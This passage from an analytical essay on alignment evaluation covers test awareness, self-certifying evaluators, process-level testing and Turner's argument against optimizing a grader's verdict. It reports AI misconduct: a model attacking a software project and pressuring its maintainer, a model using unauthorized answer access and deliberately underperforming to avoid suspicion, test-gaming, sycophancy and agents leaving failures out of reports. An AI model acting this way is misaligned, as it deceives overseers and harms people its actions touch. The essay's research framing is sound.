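Method B is the only one that produces more aligned models, but method C has the highest pass rate because it makes misaligned models better at passing. A developer who chooses by pass rate will choose C. Kutasov and colleagues used their misalignment test to choose between many versions of their training data, so the test has probably lost some independence, even for models that never trained on similar scenarios. A separate test held back until the end would avoid this problem, but only the first time the developer uses it.

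A published test can also end up in a model's pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so that data could not have included them. Later models may have been trained on web text that contains the scenarios and discussions of how an AI should respond.

Models can also recognize tests they have never seen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

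A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect.

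A LessWrong post reports a result that seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's but is compatible with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The results are compatible because the added line also revealed roughly what the benchmark measured.

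The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results very tentative. It also reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most tasks in a benchmark built to tempt models to cheat, but exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. A reward-seeking model might behave this way, because it would cheat only where it expected the grader to allow it.

Awareness of a test can therefore distort either half of the likelihood ratio. A misaligned model that works out what the test measures is more likely to pass, and a well-meaning model that guesses wrong is more likely to fail. To correct for this, a developer would need to know the size of each effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic has not provided this information for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested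 shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no indication of whether it made the model's behavior better or worse.

The same uncertainty affects evidence that models are improving. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may attack less because they are better aligned or because they are better at noticing tests.

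Developers can reduce their reliance on tests that models recognize. Besides fixed evaluations, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week agreement for Transluce, an outside research group, to examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behavior such as deception and reward-hacking. Outsiders who did not help choose the training methods have less reason to favor tests on which those methods do well.

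### Testing the training process

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the process that produces a model instead of the finished model. The process is the program that developers write to train and align a model. They would run it in many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants. Each run would produce a different model, which would then act in its own world while a second program checked for failure. Because no real person would be at risk, the tests could cover failures ranging from unfair treatment to an AI takeover.

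The proposal rests on a simple statistical guarantee. If a process fails in a share ε of the possible worlds, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* worlds drawn at random is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A process that fails in 1% of worlds has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 worlds without a failure. A developer who sees 300 successes and no failures can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 worlds.

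This would avoid some of the problems with testing a single model. The developer could observe what each model does once its world depends on it, which is too dangerous to try in reality. The program that checks for failure could also inspect the whole simulation. In the example of the diamond in the vault, it could look up where the diamond is instead of relying on the camera. That works for facts the simulation records, but a program would have more trouble deciding whether an AI had given someone good advice.

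The guarantee applies only to worlds drawn from the same distribution. Kalai acknowledges that developers would need a distribution that could plausibly have produced the real world, and that simulations might be too simple or their standards too strict. A model might also easily recognize a crude simulation as a simulation. Kalai still thinks a broad range of worlds is safer than one careful imitation of reality, because an error in that imitation could remove the guarantee.

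Cost is a more immediate obstacle, because every world requires a new training run. Developers could use small models, but the results would be weak evidence about the same process at full scale.

Developers would also be tempted to keep adjusting a process until it passed. They can test several processes in the same worlds if they write them all down first. With 100 candidates, testing in about 760 worlds leaves less than a 5% chance that any process with a failure rate of 1% or more passes. But if they change a process after seeing where it failed, those worlds have become part of its training, and the developers need new ones to test it again.

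## Whether approval-trained models count as aligned

Suppose developers have trained four models for approval, and each model's training evaluator now accepts more than 80% of its outputs. The first is a sycophant that tells users their false beliefs are right. The second argues so well for its wrong answers that evaluators accept most of them. The third is a coding agent that leaves failed steps out of its reports. The fourth is a reward-seeker with nothing wrong in its outputs. Its code works and its reports are complete because it predicts that the grader will reward this.

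If a model is aligned when that evaluator accepts it at an 80% threshold, all four models are aligned. Anyone who finds this unsatisfactory can bar the training evaluator from certifying the model, look for a better evaluator, consider more situations, or define alignment by motives, and these changes exclude different models.

| A model is aligned if | Sycophant | Convincing answerer | Overstating agent | Reward-seeker |
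|---|---|---|---|---|
| its training evaluator accepts its outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a separate but similar evaluator accepts them | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| a better-informed evaluator accepts them | No | No | No | Yes |
| its training evaluator would accept them whatever the model believed about its grader | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| it is trying to do what its principal wants | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |

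### Aligned relative to an evaluator

One response is to accept the result. "Aligned" would then mean only "aligned relative to this evaluator, on these inputs, at this threshold." An advantage of this reading is that the standard is public, so anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, question the choice of evaluator or ask for a higher threshold. Training models to meet the standard doesn't make it a bad definition of alignment, just as practicing the maneuvers in a driving test doesn't make the test a bad definition of a qualified driver.

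Developers can also write such a standard down before they see any results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for fixing the target in advance because outcomes alone can't reveal misalignment, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The paper compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time and not simply by how it turned out. An evaluator's acceptance rate is unusually easy to specify as a target, though developers could choose a different one.

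The relative reading also explains how evaluators can give opposite verdicts on the same behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) counts coaching whistleblowers among four kinds of alignment failure in leading models acting as autonomous agents. Many employers would presumably agree, but a regulator or an employee who had discovered a fraud might think the coaching was exactly what the employee needed. If alignment is relative, the model can be aligned relative to the employee and misaligned relative to the employer, and there is no further question about which of them is right.

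People usually ask whether a model is aligned because they want to rely on it where they can't check its work. Showing that a model is aligned relative to its evaluator doesn't settle this, because that verdict covers only what the evaluator checked. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses models that pursue reward or something close to it. It says the main near-term risk is that these models will fail to handle the continued development of AI safely, because they try to do well only in ways that people can check. Such a model could still be perfectly aligned relative to its evaluator.

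The qualifications are also easy to lose. "Aligned relative to evaluators who had three minutes per question" is accurate, but it will probably be shortened to "aligned" by the time it reaches a headline. A developer who kept all the qualifications could report that the evaluators accepted 84% of the answers, and wouldn't need the word "aligned".

### Barring the training evaluator from certifying

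Someone who wants "aligned" to mean more could keep the output-based definition but require certification by a different evaluator from the one used in training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post, illustrates why this might help. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and their test is whether a person can translate "I want a million pounds." Alice asks strangers in the street, and the first one who can translate the sentence really does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the test, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

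The test is the same in both cases, but Bob's poster gave people a reason to learn the answer without learning French. Training on an alignment test can similarly reward a model for passing the test without becoming aligned. It therefore makes sense to require a separate evaluator, but it is less clear that this requirement belongs in the definition of alignment.

Suppose two developers train models with identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The first developer used the certifying evaluator in training, and the second did not. The two models will behave identically in every situation, but if the definition of alignment requires that the evaluator was not used in training, only the second model can be aligned. Under that definition, a developer could also make an aligned model misaligned by training it on the evaluator for one more round, even if none of its weights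 changed.

People want to know whether a model is aligned so that they can predict what it will do, and its history matters only as evidence about that. Some other properties do depend on history. A perfect copy of a painting is still a copy, and "certified" could sensibly be defined by history too. Independence is therefore part of good testing practice because it affects how much a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned, but it doesn't determine whether the model is aligned.

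Good practice also allows exceptions, which a definition would rule out. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about Alice and Bob, points out that a developer may be able to afford only one or two attempts at training a model. Holding the test back is less useful if the developer might have to accept a model that fails it. Training on the test may be better if this makes an aligned model more likely. The reply suggests that this could work best early in training, before the model can fake a pass and while its values are still forming. The test might then be worthless as evidence about the finished model, but training on it could still have made the model better.

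Using an independent evaluator also doesn't by itself exclude any of the four models. New users will probably enjoy agreement as much as the old ones did, and a new reader of the agent's report still sees only the report. Suppose the evaluator used to train the convincing answerer has come to accept 75% of the model's wrong answers. A second evaluator who makes unrelated mistakes might accept only 40% of them. But one who is fooled by the same things will accept about 75%, even if the developer never used that evaluator in training.

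### Better-informed evaluators and more situations

A more direct remedy is to improve the evaluator. An evaluator who knows the facts will reject the sycophant's endorsements of false beliefs, one with a full set of tests or time to read the whole passage will reject the convincing wrong answers, and one who inspects the agent's files will find the missing work. The reward-seeker will still pass, because its outputs are good and closer inspection will confirm that they are.

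It is hard to say how well informed the evaluator should be. If the evaluator is defined as someone who spots every mistake, requiring their approval is the same as requiring good outputs. An evaluator who knows the outcome might reject medical advice that was sound on the available evidence but turned out badly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that a standard based on consequences has no clear time horizon, so a verdict after a week could differ from one after ten years. A sensible compromise is an evaluator with plenty of time and good tools, but only the information that was available when the model answered.

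Someone who doesn't know the correct answer to a question can sometimes detect an error by comparing responses. If two users with opposite beliefs ask the sycophant the same factual question, it will agree with both, so anyone who reads both answers can tell that at least one is wrong. Comparing responses doesn't help with the convincing answerer, which may give everyone the same wrong answer.

When no evaluator knows the truth, it might be possible to examine how a good-looking result came about. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, takes this approach to problems like the diamond in the vault. In training, an AI system predicts coherent camera images because the camera reflects a coherent world. If someone tampers with the camera to show a convincing fiction, the images are coherent because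 someone designed them that way. A method that detected this difference in mechanism could raise an alarm even if nobody knew where the diamond was.

Such a method would probably be less useful against the reward-seeker. If that model has always produced good outputs by predicting what its grader wants, the mechanism is the same in training and in use, so there is no change to detect.

To exclude the reward-seeker, a definition must consider counterfactual outputs, as the broader definition does by requiring acceptable outputs whatever the model believes its grader rewards. But that change may not exclude the other three. If the sycophant flatters out of habit, it will keep flattering users whatever it believes about graders, and they will keep accepting the flattery. A definition that excluded all four would need a better evaluator as well as a wider range of situations.

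### Training on the improved standard

A developer can also train on the improved standard. Suppose the convincing answerer gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a better evaluator accepts 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The evaluator then accepts 57 + 4 = 61 answers, well short of a threshold of 80.

If the developer then trains the model for this evaluator's approval, the model could reach the threshold in two simple ways. It could get 83 questions right while the evaluator's error rates stay the same, or it could still get 60 right but become persuasive enough that the evaluator accepts 23 of its 40 wrong answers, about 58%. Both results count equally under the definition. Correctness is now the more promising route, because each additional right answer initially adds 0.85 acceptances on average. Better evaluators therefore improve what training rewards, but training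 can still exploit their remaining mistakes.

A model that thinks about its graders can also adapt to closer checking. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented while testing Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who looked only for suspiciously good scores would have missed this.

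Training on counterfactual cases raises a similar problem. Developers could reward a model for keeping its promises even when it believes the grader rewards breaking them. The model might learn to value honesty, or it might learn that graders in this kind of situation actually reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training will change what capable reward-seekers believe about rewards in particular settings, but not what they want. The model would then pass the broader test and still behave badly in a situation where it expected something else to score well.

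### Defining alignment by motives

Christiano's definition excludes the reward-seeker because the model is trying to do what the grader rewards, which so far has matched what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues hold that a model should not count as aligned if it pleases its grader while knowing that its developers want something else. The reward-seeker with good outputs hasn't yet faced that conflict, but if it did, it would do what the grader rewards.

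A model's motives matter even if its outputs are currently faultless, because models that act alike in training can behave very differently in deployment, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out. A definition of alignment based on motives distinguishes such models before they start to behave differently.

It has more trouble with the other three. The sycophant might be trying to give people what they want but wrongly believe that they want reassurance, like someone who buys apples for a person who prefers oranges. The convincing answerer might believe everything it writes. The overstating agent might be following a habit that earned good grades in training, and following a habit may not count as trying to do anything.

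A motive-based definition therefore excludes the model with the best outputs and could include three that regularly mislead people, so it isn't just a stricter version of an output-based one. Someone who combines two medicines on a model's bad advice is in the same danger even if the model meant to help. Under Christiano's definition, such a model can still count as aligned, because competence is a separate problem that developers also have to solve.

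Defining alignment by motives solves the problem of self-certification, but only in the definition. A model can have a high acceptance rate without trying to do what people want, so successful training for approval no longer guarantees alignment. But developers still have to find out what a model's motives are. They can read its written reasoning, examine its internal activity or change its beliefs and see what it does. They could also use the results of each method as a training reward.

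One reader of Højmark and colleagues' forum post wondered whether the contrastive-belief method works partly because nobody yet includes it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust what they absorb from documents. The researchers suggest monitoring the grader gap during training. A sudden rise could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something the model recognizes as unintended. The gap remains useful evidence if developers investigate the rise and repair the grader. But if they penalize the model for a large gap, the measured gap may shrink while the actual gap stays large.

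Defining good motives as a small measured gap would recreate the original problem. The measurement would be the evaluator, and the model would count as aligned because training had made the gap small.

The other half of the definition, what the principal wants, could also make alignment self-certifying again. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact. A company whose model turns out unusually flattering could decide that it had wanted a warm and supportive model all along. Writing down the intended behavior before training makes this harder.

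Even a developer who correctly identified a model's motives at launch would have to keep checking them, because they can change while the model is in use. According to Redwood Research, fitness-seeking models may start out selfish and unambitious but later develop more coordinated, long-term misalignment, for example by influencing one another through shared text.

### Turner's argument against aiming at a grader's verdict

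Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't try to build an AI system that cares about any grader's verdict, however good the grader is. On this view, if the trouble with approval-trained models is that they please a flawed evaluator, it is a mistake to give them a better one to please.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he cares about. If he cares about working hard, he will look for ways to learn more, but if he cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work, he will look for whatever produces that judgment, including ways to fool her. Even if she were an excellent judge, he would still search for her mistakes. Similarly, an AI system that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce doesn't care about diamonds.

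The argument concerns what a system is trying to do, not how developers train it. Turner, who also wrote the essay comparing the training signal to a chisel, does not object to using a grader to shape a model. The danger comes when the model aims for a high grade and is clever enough to search widely for ways to get one.

Suppose a grader mistakenly gives the highest possible score to one bad plan in every million plans. A system that picks ten plans at random and chooses the one with the highest score has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. A system that searches ten million plans for the highest score is almost certain to find one. Turner was about 90% confident that developers would not produce a grader able to withstand this kind of search, even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the system it was grading.

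A system that cares about diamonds might have an imperfect idea of what a diamond is, but it has no reason to look for plans that exploit the imperfection. Turner argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that values steer a system's search rather than being what it searches to maximize, so they don't have to withstand attack. A system that can reflect on its own thinking will try to avoid being fooled, because being fooled would mean fewer diamonds.

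Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the risk was important but objected that the alternative has a comparable problem, because developers would have to give the system the right values. If they reward it for displaying a picture of diamonds because they mistake the picture for real diamonds, they may produce a system that values pictures of diamonds. It would pursue them just as energetically, though without trying to fool a grader. A fair comparison would weigh the chance of a model tricking its grader against the chance of a model learning slightly wrong values.

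Shah also thought a grader could be good enough without being perfect, as long as the system couldn't find and exploit its errors. The grader could see the reasoning behind a plan, or even the system's whole training history, and could refuse any plan that would make the system much more capable without improving the grader to match. The comparison between ten plans and ten million also supports Turner less than it seems to, because a real system wouldn't generate its ten plans at random. Training would have selected the process that generates them, and a mistake in training could make bad plans much more common.

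Turner replied that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, just as people love their families without an exact or fixed idea of what that involves. Shah agreed that perfection wasn't necessary but thought the wrong kind of error could still be disastrous. They left open which approach would be safer in practice. Shah's objection seems right about training, where a flawed evaluator can do damage whichever kind of system developers want. Turner's argument is more persuasive about what developers should aim for, since a model whose only goal is the grader's approval has a continuing reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

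Of the four models, the argument clearly applies only to the reward-seeker. The other three may just have habits that happened to win approval. Turner later argued, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that most of the cheating observed by then was of this kind. Models exploited gaps between what developers had specified and what they meant, but this didn't show that the models chose actions because they would maximize reward. There was no experimental data on that question at the time. The contrastive-belief experiments have since provided some evidence that training can make a model choose actions for that reason.

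### Definition, test and training target

A standard of alignment can be used to define what "aligned" means, to test whether a particular model is aligned, or to set the target that training rewards. In self-certification, one evaluator's acceptance serves all three purposes.

Developers can safely train for their own definition of alignment if they keep a separate test, and it would be strange for them not to train for it. If they define alignment as giving correct answers, they should reward correct answers, but in practice they can only reward answers that some evaluator takes to be correct. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) equates the alignment problem with this gap between what developers want and what they reward. A separate test can reveal the gap if it doesn't rely on the same evaluator.

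Acceptance can also serve as both the definition and the test of alignment if developers train for something else, such as correct programs, because a high acceptance rate is then a real finding. But if acceptance defines alignment, nobody can discover that the test was wrong. Until 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the length of the meter, so no measurement could show that the bar was the wrong length. This is reasonable for a unit of length or for jokes, but not for medical advice, where patients and doctors need to be able to find out that an evaluator was mistaken.

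Training on an alignment test usually makes the test less informative. This is fairly safe when the test covers a narrow fault, such as one known jailbreak. For a broad property like honesty, it may still be worthwhile if it improves the model, but the developer will need another test to find out whether it did. An independent definition of the property gives the new test something to measure, and without one the developer would have no reason to think that anything was missing.

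All three roles can safely coincide when the evaluator makes no mistakes that training could exploit. *Alignment via Generalization* gives the example of a sound proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, the program's acceptance guarantees the desired result. Flattery has no effect on it, and it rejects any proof that contains an error or omits a necessary step, however persuasive the proof is.

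Even a reward-seeker that optimized only for the checker's verdict would have to produce a valid proof, as long as it couldn't tamper with the program. This limits Turner's argument, because aiming at a verdict is dangerous when the grader can be wrong, and a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof. But Turner makes the argument about plans for acting in the world, and nobody has a checker of this kind for those.

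The checker's guarantee covers only the theorem as written. If a mathematician formalizes a conjecture incorrectly, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Alignment via Generalization* also cautions that not every reward used in mathematical training is perfectly aligned.

The paper contrasts proofs with self-driving cars, which people want to drive "safely and comfortably". Passengers have the final say on whether a ride was comfortable, so a developer could define comfort by how passengers felt, train the car to improve it and test the result by asking them. They don't have the final say on safety, because a passenger may give the highest rating to a ride in which the car narrowly missed a cyclist the passenger never saw.
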